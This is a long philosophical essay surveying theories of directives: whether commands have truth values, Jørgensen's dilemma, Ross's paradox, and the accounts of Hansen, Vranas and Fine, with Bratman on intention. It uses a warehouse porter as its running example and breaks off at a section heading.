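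A porter who believes all five lines believes that leaving the box guarantees V, but the lines don't give him a reason to avoid V, so they don't yet explain why he should move the box. If V is a fine, he will presumably want to avoid it, but then the explanation relies on a desire, as the Humean claims. If V is "the warehouse rules are broken", a porter who resigned this morning can accept the whole derivation without moving the box. If V is "something bad happens", the question is whether believing that something is bad can amount to wanting to avoid it. Lewis argues against a similar idea in his proof.

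The Humean can readily accept all this. One general desire, to avoid V, would turn every belief about obligation into a motive, just as a wish to do as one is told turns every belief about the foreman's orders into one. But Smith thought, in *The Moral Problem*, that this misdescribes decent people. Someone who clears the boxes so that his colleague won't fall cares about the colleague, whereas someone who cares about the colleague only as a way of avoiding a violation seems to have a fetish about rules. In either case, the porter's motive doesn't come from the belief alone. Anderson's reduction therefore strongly supports the claim that obligations need no logic of their own, but it neither supports nor weakens the claim that they need a separate attitude.

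### Commands as statements about commanding

In "General Semantics" (1970), David Lewis proposed a way to treat commands as true or false. On his analysis, a foreman's command "Leave no box in the store room" is short for "I command you to leave no box in the store room", with the same underlying structure, meaning and truth value. It is true on a given occasion if the speaker is then commanding the hearer to leave no box there. Lewis did not extend the method to ordinary statements. "The earth is flat" can't be short for "I state that the earth is flat", because the first is false, while the second may be true if the speaker is stating that the earth is flat.

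The analysis can explain why "That's false" is an odd reply to the foreman's order, but not why "That's true" is just as odd. When the foreman gives the order, he makes it true that he is giving it, so denying it would be like telling a man who has just said "I promise" that he doesn't. But then "That's true" should be a correct, if boring, reply. The analysis also has trouble with orders from people who lack authority. If a stranger walks in from the street and says "Leave no box in the store room", he may not succeed in commanding anything, so "That's false" could be a correct reply. The porter would still say "You can't give me orders" instead.

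A more serious problem is that the analysis makes the order a statement about the foreman, so the porter can't infer from it an order about Box 7. Hansen quotes a parallel example from the legal theorist Aleksander Peczenik. Jesus said "love your neighbour", but if the command is just the fact that he said this, "love Mr. X" doesn't follow even if Mr. X is your neighbour, because Jesus never said anything about Mr. X. Lewis's analysis makes commands truth-apt, but it doesn't capture the inference that made truth-aptness attractive.

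### Commands as "must" sentences

Lewis took a different view in a later paper. According to *Fine-tuning natural language imperatives* (2014), by the linguist Magdalena Kaufmann, he imagined in 1979 a master who gives a slave orders and permissions. At any moment, some courses of action are permissible for the slave. "Do *A*" means that the slave must do *A*, that is, that he does *A* in every permissible course. If that isn't already true when the master speaks, the range of permissible courses shrinks until it is. Kaufmann agreed that "Do *A*" means "You must do *A*", but saw that this rather magical adjustment still had to be explained, and that the account still had to cover imperatives that aren't commands, such as "Take the A-train" said to a visitor who wants to get to Harlem.

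Kaufmann relies on Angelika Kratzer's standard theory of the meaning of "must". We take all possible situations that fit the relevant facts and rank them by some set of rules, goals or preferences. One situation is at least as good as another if it satisfies every rule that the other does. "Must *A*" is true if *A* holds in all the best situations. In Kaufmann's example, Jon has a permit for one car park but has left his car in another, and the university's regulations require people who do this to pay a fine. He pays in all the best situations compatible with what he has done, so "Jon must pay" is true.

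If the foreman's order has this meaning, the inference about Box 7 is valid. Among the situations the porter could bring about, those that rank best by the foreman's wishes have no box in the store room. Box 7 is a box, so it is out of the room in all of those situations, and the porter must get it out. Unlike Lewis's 1970 analysis, this one does not require the foreman to have thought of Box 7.

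People don't hear the order as a statement because it carries presuppositions, conditions that the context must meet before the sentence can be used. In *Iffy Endorsements*, Kaufmann and Kaufmann (2021) take an imperative to presuppose that the hearer faces a particular decision and that the sentence helps to settle it. Kaufmann adds that the speaker must regard it as open whether the hearer will comply, which is why "Go to confession, but I know you won't" sounds wrong. Together, these presuppositions limit imperatives to contexts in which "You must …" would also serve as an order or advice. Speakers can never use an imperative to report a requirement, so they have no clear sense of when an imperative would be true.

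Kaufmann and Kaufmann's evidence comes from short conversations. When someone says she is thinking of hosting a dinner, a friend can reply, "If you want to host the dinner, you have to buy a bigger dining table, so don't even think about it." But it sounds odd to reply, "If you want to host the dinner, buy a bigger dining table, so don't even think about it." A rival theory by Cleo Condoravdi and Sven Lauer attributes the oddness to a clash of preferences. An imperative commits the speaker to favouring what it calls for, and here the speaker seems first to go along with the dinner and then to oppose it. Kaufmann and Kaufmann point out that "If you want to host the dinner, buy a bigger dining table, so yeah, do host it" is equally odd, though it contains no such clash. On their explanation, the "if" clause supposes that she will host, and within that supposition the imperative can only settle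 what to do about the table. A sentence with "have to" can describe what hosting would involve, which can help someone decide whether to host.

This theory accounts better than Lewis's 1970 theory for why "That's false" is an odd reply to an imperative. When the inspector says "You must clear the store room" to report the rule book, the porter can reply "That's false, they changed the rule last week." When the foreman says the same words as an order, that reply is as odd as it would be to an imperative. Yet the sentence is declarative both times, and it presumably means the same. So the fact that we can't call an order false is weaker evidence that it lacks truth conditions than many philosophers have supposed. "That's true" is also an odd reply to the foreman's "must", as we would expect on this theory.

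The presuppositions may hide exactly the evidence that would count against the theory. If an imperative always occurs where its truth conditions are invisible, people's intuitions can never confirm that it has any. The support has to come from the close but imperfect parallels with "must". Lauer, in *Performative uses and the temporal interpretation of modals*, observes that "You must leave" can easily create an obligation, while "You are obligated to leave" apparently can't, even though linguists usually give the two the same truth conditions. Whether a sentence can serve as an order therefore seems to depend on more than its truth conditions.

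Kaufmann and Kaufmann also say that when an imperative is acceptable in its context, the proposition it expresses simply joins the common ground, the information that the people in a conversation take for granted. The foreman's order would be there alongside the fact that Box 7 is a box. Roberts disagrees, and holds that imperatives update a separate body of shared goals that reflects the speakers' plans and priorities. Even if Kaufmann and Kaufmann are right, the porter needs more than the common ground to act. "Must" is always relative to some ranking, and a porter can accept that clearing the room ranks best by the foreman's wishes without giving those wishes any weight.

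### Hansen's argument that there are no inferences between commands

Hansen thinks it was a mistake from the start to look for a meaning that would let us infer one command from another, because people don't make such inferences. They do say things like "Read all of Nabokov's novels, so read *Pnin*", but "so" doesn't always mark a logical inference. In "The car isn't working properly, so take the bus", the first half gives a reason for the advice, and nobody who agrees with Poincaré could think the advice follows from it logically. To separate the two uses, Hansen replaces "so" with "It follows logically from this". This works in "I have read all of Nabokov's novels. It follows logically from this that I have read *Pnin*" and in "John ought to read all of Nabokov's novels. It follows logically from this that he ought to read *Pnin*." But "Read all of Nabokov's novels. It follows logically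 from this: read *Pnin*!" sounds confused, and it is unclear whether the speaker is giving a second command or talking about the first.

Part of the oddity may just be English grammar, which doesn't allow an imperative after "that", so Hansen has to use a colon instead. And some examples look much like inferences. In one of Kaufmann's, a speaker tells someone to take any of the books on the desk, points out that a certain Japanese grammar is among them, and then tells him to take the grammar. Hansen would say the last step is a new command, which the speaker motivates by pointing to the old one.

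Hansen also describes a passenger who believes the airport is to the north and orders a taxi driver to go there. If the airport is to the south-west and the driver goes north, the passenger will blame her for not going where he asked. Hansen concludes that he never ordered her to drive north, even by implication. The example is weaker than it seems, because the premise that the airport is to the north is false, so no one should expect the conclusion to hold. A valid inference also doesn't require anyone to have stated its conclusion. Hansen makes the same point about ordinary logic, which doesn't force people to assert everything that follows from their assertions.

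The constructive half of the paper is more convincing, because it explains the porter's reasoning whether or not commands have a logic. It starts with the set of commands in force. Each command has a matching descriptive sentence that is true if someone satisfies the command and false if someone violates it. A deontic statement such as "Box 7 ought to be out of the store room" is true if satisfying a command in the set requires Box 7 to be out. The porter applies ordinary logic to the descriptive sentences and reports the result with "ought". In another paper, Hansen reconstructs existing systems of deontic logic in this way, representing the commands in the semantics.

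The method can also be used when commands conflict. Suppose the foreman says "Clear the store room and lock it" and the manager says "Leave the store room as it is and sweep the yard." The porter can't obey both. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything, but Hansen can define "ought" so that the conflict doesn't make everything obligatory. On one definition, the porter ought to do what the foreman says and also ought to do what the manager says. On another, he ought only to do one or the other. Hansen sees no need to choose between the definitions, since people talk about obligations in both ways.

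Hansen has still not turned commands into beliefs. The commands remain in the set, without truth values, and the true or false statements are about them. A porter could represent the set as a list of beliefs about who ordered what and deduce everything the orders require, but he would have to do more than deduce to treat an item on the list as something to do. Hansen makes a similar remark about machines that issue tax bills or parking tickets. Such a machine may produce a new demand whenever its rules require one, but it does so because the authorities want it to work that way, and Hansen does not count its output as the conclusion of a logical inference.

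### Knowing a norm and accepting it

Georg Henrik von Wright, who founded modern deontic logic in the 1950s, drew the distinction that this argument depends on. In *Norm and Action* (1963) he separated a norm, which prescribes, from a norm-proposition, which is a true or false claim that a norm exists. The foreman may lay down a norm by saying "You must clear the store room", while the inspector who says the same words states a norm-proposition. Hansen reports that David Makinson complained at a 1998 conference that deontic logicians worked as if nobody had ever heard of the distinction.

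The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the same gap from the perspective of people living under the rules. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagined an observer who records how a population behaves at traffic lights. For the observer, a red light is a sign that people will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain. The drivers treat it as a signal *to* stop and as a reason to criticise anyone who doesn't. Hart said that they take the internal point of view, meaning that they use the rule as a standard for their own conduct and other people's. This doesn't require any special feeling about red lights.

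Hart's observer may know only that people tend to stop, but someone can know the rule itself in full detail and still not accept it. In Joseph Raz's example, a meat-eater at dinner with a vegetarian friend says, "You shouldn't eat that, it has meat in it." He has applied his friend's principle correctly, but he doesn't accept it and may order the dish himself.

Someone who thinks that norms are facts can answer that these are the wrong beliefs. The meat-eater believes what vegetarianism requires and the inspector believes what the rule book requires, but neither need believe that anyone *really* ought to comply. On this reply, accepting a norm is believing that one really ought to follow it. This is probably the best candidate for a belief that could amount to acceptance, and nothing in von Wright's distinction rules it out. But the depressed porter is still a problem, because he says "I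 really ought to move those boxes" and stays in his chair. Adding a further belief, that he accepts the norm, would not help, because people can be wrong about what they accept. A man may sincerely believe that he accepts the rule about clearing the store room even though he has never carried a box.

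## The view that commands have a logic of their own

A porter who accepts the foreman's orders still has to work out what they require of him. Hansen denies that one command ever follows from another, and would have the porter reason with statements about the orders instead. Defenders of a logic of imperatives think he can infer one command directly from another. If they are right, commands may have different rules of inference from beliefs, or the same rules may apply to both even though a command is not something one can believe.

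### Jørgensen's dilemma

Vranas (2010), in *Imperatives, Logic of*, imagines a restaurant with a sign telling people not to enter unless they have a reservation and are properly dressed. You see a well-dressed woman about to go in and tell her not to enter if she doesn't have a reservation. When she asks why, you answer that it follows from the sign. This seems to be a good inference from one command to another.

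The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen described the problem with such inferences in 1938. By the usual definition, an argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. The command on the sign and your advice to the woman are neither true nor false, so by this definition they can't be the premise and conclusion of a valid argument. Yet the step from the command to the advice looks as secure as any in logic. Commands also seem to contradict each other, as "Enter" and "Don't enter" do, which would be odd if logic did not apply to them.

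Lewis and Kaufmann respond to the dilemma by giving commands truth values, while Hansen denies that the inferences are real. Defenders of a logic of imperatives accept that commands lack truth values and that the inferences are real, so they look for something other than truth that a valid argument could preserve.

### Dubislav's device and Hare's split

In 1937, the German philosopher Walter Dubislav had already suggested a method for inferring one command from another. In his method, each command has a matching description of how things will be if people do as the speaker wants. We use ordinary logic to infer a second description from the first, then turn the second into a command. In the example that Hansen reports, Dubislav starts from "Thou shalt not kill". The matching description is that no human being kills any other. Cain and Abel are human beings, so Cain does not kill Abel. The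 corresponding command is "Cain shall not kill Abel". Dubislav's only other condition was that both commands must come from the same authority.

The method works just as easily for the porter's order. We describe a store room with no box in it, add that Box 7 is a box, infer that Box 7 is not in the store room, and turn this back into the command "Do not leave Box 7 there."

Jørgensen adopted Dubislav's proposal, and Hare thought it could be simpler still. Hare split a sentence into its descriptor (the state of affairs) and its dictor (the mark of statement or command). On his account, we don't need to translate commands into statements and back, because we can reason with the descriptors first, and then "we could add whichever set of dictors we pleased".

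Hansen points out that the two methods count exactly the same inferences as valid, and shows that several later definitions do too. For example, Nicholas Rescher defined a command inference as valid if people cannot satisfy all the premises without satisfying the conclusion. People satisfy a command exactly when its matching description is true, so on Rescher's definition an inference is valid if the descriptions of the premises cannot all be true while the description of the conclusion is false. This is the ordinary definition of validity applied to the descriptions, and none of these accounts gives commands any rules of their own.

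One set of rules is simpler than two, but the borrowing needs some justification, since it doesn't work for every kind of sentence. If a man is staying at his sister's place in San Francisco, then he is staying in San Francisco. Yet, as Hansen observes, I can doubt that he is staying at his sister's place without doubting that he is in San Francisco.

Hare's justification was that anyone who accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion must have misunderstood something. In his example, someone who agrees to take all the boxes to the station, and agrees that this is one of the boxes, but refuses to take it, can't have understood what he agreed to. Hansen replies that accepting a command may depend on who gives it and when. A djinni who owes somebody three wishes can accept the third and refuse the fourth, even if the fourth merely repeats part of the third. Hare could answer that nobody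 has to issue the conclusion as a separate order, because agreeing to the third wish already commits the djinni to that part of it. But if accepting a command just means trying to satisfy it, Hare's test shows only what else the djinni will satisfy if he succeeds.

Borrowing from ordinary logic causes worse trouble when we mix commands with facts, as the porter has to do. Alfred MacKay gave this example: "Go fly a kite. You are going to drop dead. Therefore, drop dead." The first sentence becomes the description "You fly a kite", and the second is already a description. Together they imply that you drop dead, and Dubislav's method lets us turn that into a command. The method doesn't track which premise was an order and which was a prediction, so an agent that reasoned this way would treat every forecast as an instruction.

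### Ross's paradox

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross found a problem that arises even without a factual premise. If you post the letter, you post it or burn it, so by Dubislav's method, "Post the letter" implies "Post the letter or burn it."

Ross did not object to this inference if it concerns only satisfaction, since anyone who posts the letter satisfies both commands. But he thought it evidently false that the second command is in force whenever the first is. One reason is that "or" in a command usually leaves the choice to the hearer. In Hansen's example, Romeo hands Mercutio a letter and asks him to post it or burn it, and Mercutio may reasonably conclude that he is free to burn it. If an order to post a letter implied an order to post it or burn it, anyone who gave the first order would seem to permit burning the letter.

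Some philosophers reply that the inference is valid and that "Post the letter or burn it" is merely misleading when the speaker wants the letter posted. Ordinary statements can mislead in the same way. If I know the scissors are in the drawer and tell you they are in the drawer or the shed, I have said something true, but you will assume I don't know which. Jaakko Hintikka gave a reply of this kind to Ross. On this view, the permission to burn the letter comes from our expectation that speakers will say all they want done, not from what the command means.

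Hansen doubts that this is enough, and uses an argument from Ota Weinberger in which nobody says anything misleading. Suppose I am ordered to post a letter, but the postal workers are on strike and the boxes are locked. I reason that I was implicitly ordered to post the letter or burn it, that I can't post it, and that I should therefore burn it. This is absurd, but an officer explicitly ordered to travel via Coldstream or Berwick can sensibly use the same reasoning to conclude that he should go via Berwick if the Coldstream road is blocked. Hansen concludes that defenders of the inference must treat explicit commands differently from derived ones, while ordinary logic lets us reason from a derived conclusion just as we would from a premise.

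I think this shows less than Hansen supposes, because something similar happens with beliefs. A porter who believes that Box 7 is in the store room can infer that it is in the store room or the river. If he then finds that it isn't in the store room, he shouldn't conclude that it is in the river.

He should drop the "or" statement, because he has lost his only ground for it. Likewise, the only ground for "Post the letter or burn it" was the order to post the letter. If the strike cancels that order, it also cancels whatever we derived from it. If the order is still in force, burning the letter would make it impossible to post the letter after the strike. So anyone who reasons from a derived command has to remember what it was derived from, but the same is true of derived beliefs.

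A different response is to weaken the logic. Relevance logics, like the one Anderson used in 1967, can block the step from "You post the letter" to "You post it or burn it". But Ross also noticed trouble with "and", and relevance logics usually keep the step from "*A* and *B*" to "*A*". Suppose the neighbours have complained about noise, and a mother tells her son, "Close the window and play the piano." He plays with the window wide open and says that he obeyed her implied order to play the piano. Hansen takes his mother's annoyance as evidence that she gave no such order. (Anthony Kenny's logic, which asks whether a plan satisfies all the speaker's wishes, blocks both inferences but allows other strange ones.)

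The piano case seems less damaging than the letter case. The son can properly say "I have to play the piano" when a friend asks him to come out. His only mistake is thinking he deserves credit for doing half of what his mother asked. Someone ordered to post a letter cannot properly say "I have to post it or burn it" and then treat burning it as half a success.

Kit Fine's account, in "Compliance and Command I" (2018), treats the two cases differently in just this way. Fine starts with the actions that comply with a command, and counts an action only if all of it is relevant. Posting the letter complies exactly with "Post the letter", but posting it while whistling does not, because the whistling is irrelevant. "Post the letter or burn it" has two kinds of complying action, posting and burning, and so offers a choice between them. One command follows from another if it meets two conditions:

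- Every action that complies with the premise contains an action that complies with the conclusion.
- Every action that complies with the conclusion is part of an action that complies with the premise.

Ross's inference meets the first condition but not the second, because burning the letter is not part of posting it. The piano inference meets both, since playing the piano is part of closing the window and playing. The porter's inference also meets both, since taking Box 7 out is part of clearing the room. Fine's rules differ from the ordinary rules for truth, on which "*A*" always implies "*A* or *B*". His rules are harder to apply to conditional commands, such as "If it rains, run". In *Compliance and Command III*, Fine (2024) looks for something analogous to actions that could comply with or contravene such a command.

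### Vranas's pairs

Vranas begins with conditional commands. Suppose the foreman says, "If the lift is working, use it." If the lift is working, the porter satisfies the command by using it and violates it by not using it. If the lift is broken, he does neither, and Vranas says he *avoids* the command. Hare's descriptor can't represent this third case, because a single description is either true or false.

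Vranas therefore models a command as an ordered pair ⟨*S*, *V*⟩ of propositions that can't both be true. *S* is the proposition that someone satisfies the command, and *V* that someone violates it. The command's context is "*S* or *V*", which covers the situations in which it applies. Outside the context, people avoid the command, neither satisfying nor violating it. For an unconditional command such as "Use the lift", *V* is the negation of *S*, so nobody can avoid it.

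Negating a command swaps the two propositions, so "If the lift is working, don't use it" is ⟨*V*, *S*⟩. Vranas's rule for joining two commands with "and" is that we violate the combination if we violate at least one of them, avoid it if we avoid both, and satisfy it otherwise. Take "If the lift is working, bring down Box 7" and "If the lift isn't working, bring down Box 7." The porter always avoids one of these, so he can never satisfy both. But together they plainly amount to "Bring down Box 7", and Vranas's rule gives this result, because the porter violates one or the other exactly when he fails to bring down the box.

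The third case is also a problem for the idea that valid arguments between commands preserve satisfaction. Suppose a university website says, "If your test score is at least 600, apply." The command "If your score is at least 700, apply" seems to follow. But someone with a score of 650 who applies satisfies the first command and avoids the second, so the argument doesn't preserve satisfaction. The argument from the original command to "If your score is at least 500, apply" looks invalid, yet it does preserve satisfaction, since anyone who scores at least 600 and applies has also scored at least 500 and applied. Preserving non-violation isn't enough for validity either. Someone who applies violates neither "Apply" nor "If you don't apply, kill yourself", but the second command doesn't seem to follow from the first.

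Validity might preserve another feature of commands, which is whether they are binding. Vranas (2011) says in *New Foundations for Imperative Logic II* that "Surrender!" is binding if you have a reason to surrender, whether or not you do so. Vranas (2015) sets out the full theory in *New foundations for imperative logic III*, using reasons to cover arguments that contain commands, statements or both.

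On this theory, a reason is a fact that favours one proposition over another. A fact *supports* a command if it favours satisfying the command over violating it. A fact *guarantees* a statement if the statement must be true whenever the fact exists. Vranas uses *sustains* for both relations. For example, the fact that you lied and promised to apologise guarantees "You lied" and normally supports "Apologise".

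An argument is then valid if and only if, necessarily, every fact that sustains all its premises also sustains its conclusion. If the premises include several commands, we first combine them into one. For arguments that contain only statements, this agrees with the ordinary definition, because a true statement always has at least one fact that guarantees it, namely the fact that it is true.

### From a command to a command

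The restaurant sign is an example that uses only commands. If you lack a reservation or proper clothes, you satisfy the sign's command by staying out and violate it by going in. If you have no reservation, you satisfy the advice "Don't enter if you don't have a reservation" by staying out and violate it by going in.

Staying out without a reservation is one way of satisfying the sign's command, and going in without one is one way of violating it. So any fact that favours every way of satisfying the command over every way of violating it also favours staying out without a reservation over going in without one, which means that it supports the advice. Since this holds for every such fact, the argument is valid. It is valid even if the woman has a reservation and therefore avoids the advice.

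A quicker test works for many arguments from one command to another. Vranas distinguishes two notions of support, and on one of them, a theorem he proves implies that one command follows from another if the conclusion applies only where the premise applies and violating the conclusion always involves violating the premise. The step from a score of 600 to 700 passes this test. The step from 600 to 500 fails because "If your score is at least 500, apply" applies to people whom the original command doesn't cover.

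### From commands and facts to commands

One of Vranas's mixed examples runs as follows:

1. Disarm the bomb.
2. Any reason you have to disarm the bomb is also a reason to cut the wire.
3. So, cut the wire.

Any fact that sustains both premises supports disarming the bomb, so it is a reason to disarm it. It also guarantees that the second premise is true, so it must be a reason to cut the wire too, and therefore supports the conclusion. People would more naturally say "You can disarm the bomb only if you cut the wire", but Vranas counts the argument with that premise as valid only if the premise makes every reason for disarming the bomb a reason for cutting the wire.

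One of his surprising verdicts is that this argument is invalid: "If you drink at the party, don't drive afterwards. You are going to drink. So, don't drive." Suppose you have sworn not to drive if you drink, and your daughter will die unless you drive her to hospital after the party. You have a very strong reason to stay sober and drive her. You are going to drink anyway, but you still have that reason to drive her, so the premises don't support "Don't drive."

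Vranas thinks the argument looks valid because we hear "You are going to drink" as "You can't avoid drinking." If you can't avoid drinking, then whatever you do, you will either satisfy both "If you drink, don't drive" and "Don't drive" or violate both. He suggests that the same reasons support any two commands related in this way. On that assumption, the argument with "You can't avoid drinking" as its premise is valid. This seems right, and it explains why the advice sounds sensible to someone who has already been drinking.

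A similar pair of arguments shows the mistake in MacKay's kite example. From "Either marry him or dump him" and "Don't marry him", it follows that you should dump him. But this doesn't follow from "Either marry him or dump him" and "You are not going to marry him." If it did, it would still follow after we added that you aren't going to dump him either, because on Vranas's definition adding a factual premise never makes a valid argument invalid. By the same reasoning, it would also follow that you should marry him. The command and the two predictions would then imply both that you should marry him and that you should dump him, which they don't.

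An agent therefore has to know whether it holds "You don't marry him" as an order or as a forecast, since the two have different consequences. This is a good argument for marking directives, but it doesn't require a separate store, because a mark on each item would be enough. Hare's dictor was already such a mark. His mistake was to think we could ignore the marks while reasoning and add them at the end.

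### Vranas on the letter and Box 7

Vranas's verdict on Ross's argument depends on the difference between strong and weak support. Suppose you have promised to resign today. This fact favours every way of resigning today over every way of not resigning today, so it *strongly* supports "Resign today." It doesn't favour resigning next year over never resigning, since you would break your promise in either case, so it doesn't strongly support "Resign." But it *weakly* supports "Resign," because a fact weakly supports a command if it strongly supports some command with the same context that can't be satisfied without also satisfying the first.

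In the same way, a promise to post a letter strongly supports "Post the letter" but doesn't strongly support "Post the letter or burn it", because it doesn't favour burning the letter over leaving it on the table. The promise does weakly support the second command, since anyone who posts the letter will satisfy that command. Ross's argument is therefore valid if validity preserves weak support and invalid if it preserves strong support. Vranas thinks people's intuitions about the argument conflict in a way nobody can resolve, largely because people are responding to these two kinds of support.

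That diagnosis is plausible, but neither notion of support validates all and only the inferences we wanted. Weak support validates the argument from "Apply" to "If you don't apply, kill yourself", as Vranas acknowledges. Strong support excludes inferences we want to keep. Suppose the porter's only reason to clear the store room is that an inspector will fail the warehouse if she finds any box there. This fact strongly supports "Leave no box in the store room." But it doesn't favour removing only Box 7 over removing none, so it doesn't strongly support "Do not leave Box 7 there." If we use strong support to reject Ross's argument, we also have to reject the porter's, which was one of the inferences that made a logic of commands seem necessary. Fine's test does better here because it validates the porter's inference but not Ross's.

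Even with weak support, the porter's inference from "Box 7 is a box" to his conclusion isn't quite valid. Suppose the best plan is to flatten Box 7 and leave the cardboard in the store room, but the porter isn't going to do that. Box 7 is still a box, and he has good reason to leave no box in the room, but he has no reason to take Box 7 out. His case is like that of the driver who is going to drink. If he can't change the fact that Box 7 is a box, then he can't clear the room of boxes without removing it, and the inference is valid on Vranas's assumption about equivalent commands. In everyday reasoning we leave out the premise that he can't change this fact, because we don't think of flattening the box.

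Conflicting orders are a more practical problem. If the foreman tells the porter to clear the store room and the manager tells him to leave it as it is, nobody could satisfy the combined command, and Vranas assumes that no fact could support it. Since no fact sustains the premises, it is trivially true that every fact that sustains them also sustains any conclusion. The two orders therefore imply that the porter should sing, and even that he is singing. Contradictory beliefs have the same effect in ordinary logic, but a porter with two bosses may have contradictory orders without anyone having made a mistake. Hansen's method is more useful to him because it can define "ought" so that the conflict doesn't imply everything.

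### Williams on permissions

In 1963, Bernard Williams argued that inference between commands is impossible, whatever definition of validity we choose. His target was arguments of the form "Do *x* or *y*; don't do *x*; so, do *y*." Hare later gave the example of an officer who has to travel from London to Edinburgh and is ordered, "Go via Coldstream or Berwick," then a little later, "Don't go via Coldstream." Hare thought it followed that the officer should go via Berwick.

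Williams argued that the first order permits the officer to go via Coldstream and the second withdraws that permission, so whoever gives both orders has changed his mind. The premises of an argument must all hold at once, but here the second order replaces the first, so the two can't serve as premises for an inference. Williams made the same point about the step from premise to conclusion. "Sing" doesn't permit you to dance without singing, while "Sing or dance" does, so someone who says the first and then the second has also changed his mind.

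Hare replied that the permission to go via Coldstream is only suggested, and that later words can cancel it. If a man says the tickets are upstairs or in the car, and then adds that they aren't in the car, he hasn't contradicted himself. In *Is Imperative Inference Impossible?*, Clark-Younger likewise compares these permissions to conversational implicatures, which hearers gather from a remark beyond what it means, and argues that we should ignore them when setting out an argument. Hansen finds the comparison with the tickets unconvincing because the man only made it seem that the tickets could be in either place, whereas the commander really did leave the choice of route to the officer and then took it away.

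Clark-Younger raises three further objections. Williams did not consider other valid forms of argument in which the permissions don't differ. When the permissions do differ, a change of mind is not the only possible explanation. Williams also accepted that commands can contradict each other and have a form of negation, and a definition of valid inference follows naturally from this.

Hansen gives an example that fits the second of these objections, although he uses it for a different purpose. An officer has orders to go via Coldstream or Berwick, and her husband asks her not to go via Coldstream. Nobody has changed their mind, yet she can work out that she should go via Berwick.

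Vranas goes further and argues that an inference can survive a real change of mind. Suppose an examiner tells candidates to answer any two of three questions. A minute later he says that he has changed his mind and they must not answer both the first and the last, so they must answer either the first two or the last two. His inference is legitimate because it relies on the requirement to answer two questions, which still stands, and not on the permission to choose questions one and three, which he has withdrawn.

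The same distinction resolves the officer's case. The order not to go via Coldstream removes one of his options, but he is still under orders to use one of the two roads. On Vranas's definition, he would violate the combined order by taking any route that doesn't go through Berwick, so "Go via Berwick" follows.

Williams has a better case against arguments like Ross's, whose conclusions seem to give the hearer more freedom than the premises. The examiner, by contrast, only narrows his candidates' options. A defender of "Sing, so sing or dance" has to say that a person can draw the conclusion without issuing it as a new command, and that it permits nothing until someone issues it. Vranas's definition of validity allows for this, because it concerns what facts support and doesn't require anyone to utter the conclusion. But if we treat the permission as part of what "or" means in a command,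 as Fine does, we should agree with Williams that the conclusion doesn't follow. We can still reject his claim that no command ever follows from others.

### What the logic owes to facts about reasons

Vranas gives commands their own kind of content, the pair, and defines validity without calling any command true. But the definition relies throughout on whether facts favour one thing over another, and a statement that they do is true or false. He treats favouring as primitive and leaves it to others to determine which facts are reasons. The porter therefore can't use this logic to work out whether the foreman's order gives him any reason to clear the store room, only what else he would have reason to do if it did.

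The dependence is clearest in arguments from statements to commands. Vranas holds that the command "Tell the truth" follows validly from the premise that your having sworn to tell the truth is an undefeated reason to do so. A reason is undefeated if no further fact takes away its support. The argument breaks Poincaré's rule as usually stated, because its only premise is a statement. This would have troubled Hare less than one might expect, because he held that some uses of "ought" imply commands, and he meant the rule to exclude only premises that make no evaluation. The facts about the number of boxes in the store room still imply no command by themselves.

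Someone who thinks that directives are beliefs about norms might now say that commands are unnecessary. If the porter believes that he has an undefeated reason to move Box 7, he can already infer "Move Box 7", so he may not need to store the command as well. Vranas can reply that commands are not equivalent to facts about reasons, even though some of those facts imply commands. "Marry me" does not imply that you have any reason to marry the speaker, although Vranas thinks it does imply that some fact could be such a reason. Similarly, the existence of a reason to tell the truth does not imply "Tell the truth", because there may be a better reason to lie.

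Vranas also considers the objection that we could replace every inference between commands with an inference between statements. He replies that coordinates let us turn any geometrical argument into algebra, but geometrical reasoning is still useful because it is often more straightforward. This is a good defence of reasoning with commands, but it implies that an agent could manage without it. Designers who kept an agent's commands in a separate form for this reason alone would be doing so for convenience.

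The theory also doesn't explain the attitude of accepting a command. Vranas defines endorsing a statement as believing that it is true, and endorsing a command as believing that it is binding, meaning that there is an undefeated reason to do what it calls for. A porter who endorses "Move Box 7" therefore has a belief about his reasons, but the depressed porter has the same belief and doesn't move the box.

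## The view that directives are plans

On the planning view, the depressed porter lacks a plan to move Box 7. A plan settles what to do, whereas a belief about reasons can leave that open and a desire usually does. Philosophers who hold this view think ordinary logic applies to plans much as it does to beliefs.

### Bratman on intention

Anscombe began with intentional action and explained intention from there. Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) began instead with people deciding in advance what they will do. A porter who decides at nine o'clock to bring Box 7 down at one can tell the driver when to have the van ready, and he can stop thinking about the box until then. If his beliefs and desires favoured noon just as much, they can't explain why he now treats one o'clock as fixed.

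Once he has decided, he also needs a reason to reopen the question. If he compared noon with one o'clock again every ten minutes, he would gain nothing from having decided and would use up his limited time and attention. In a 1987 book, Bratman listed this inertia, or resistance to being reconsidered, as one of the central facts about intentions, along with their control over conduct and their use as starting points for further planning.

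Intentions must also be jointly achievable, meaning that a person could carry them all out in a world where his beliefs are true. In Bratman's example, someone can want to play basketball and finish a paper today while knowing that he can't do both, but he would be irrational to intend both. Bratman's reason for this requirement is practical, since nobody can coordinate anything around a plan that is bound to fail.

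His best-known case concerns an ambidextrous man who plays two video games at once, guiding a missile towards a target in each. Both games are hard, and the man doubts he will hit either target. He also knows he can't hit both, because the machines shut down if he is about to do so. He gets a reward for hitting either one, so he sensibly tries for each, and through skill he hits target 1.

Bratman says that the player hit target 1 intentionally. But if the player intended to hit it, he also intended to hit target 2, because he was trying for both in the same way. He would then have had two intentions that he knew could not both succeed, which would be irrational, and the way he played was not irrational. Bratman concludes that the player intended neither hit, although he wanted each and tried for each. (He may have intended to *try* for each.) A critic could answer that nobody can try to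 hit a target without intending to hit it, and that the rule against inconsistent intentions therefore has exceptions. Even then, the player would need an excuse for having conflicting intentions, but not for having conflicting desires.

The rule might come from belief. Paul Grice and Gilbert Harman held that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. If so, inconsistent intentions would involve inconsistent beliefs. Bratman doubts this because a cyclist who knows he gets absent-minded on his bicycle can plan to stop at the bookshop on his way home without believing that he will. Requiring only a belief that one is more likely than not to do it doesn't help. Suppose the porter's credence is 0.6 that he will move Box 7 today and 0.6 that he will sweep the yard. If the two are independent, his credence that he will do both is only 0.36. He could then rationally intend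 to do each job but not both, even though intentions are supposed to combine into larger plans.

*The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) defends the older view that an intention is a desire paired with a belief. A Humean could say that when the porter settled on one o'clock, he acquired a new desire to stick to that time. This may be true, but a desire that resists reconsideration and must not conflict with other such desires is already most of what Bratman meant by an intention.

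### Worlds paired with plans

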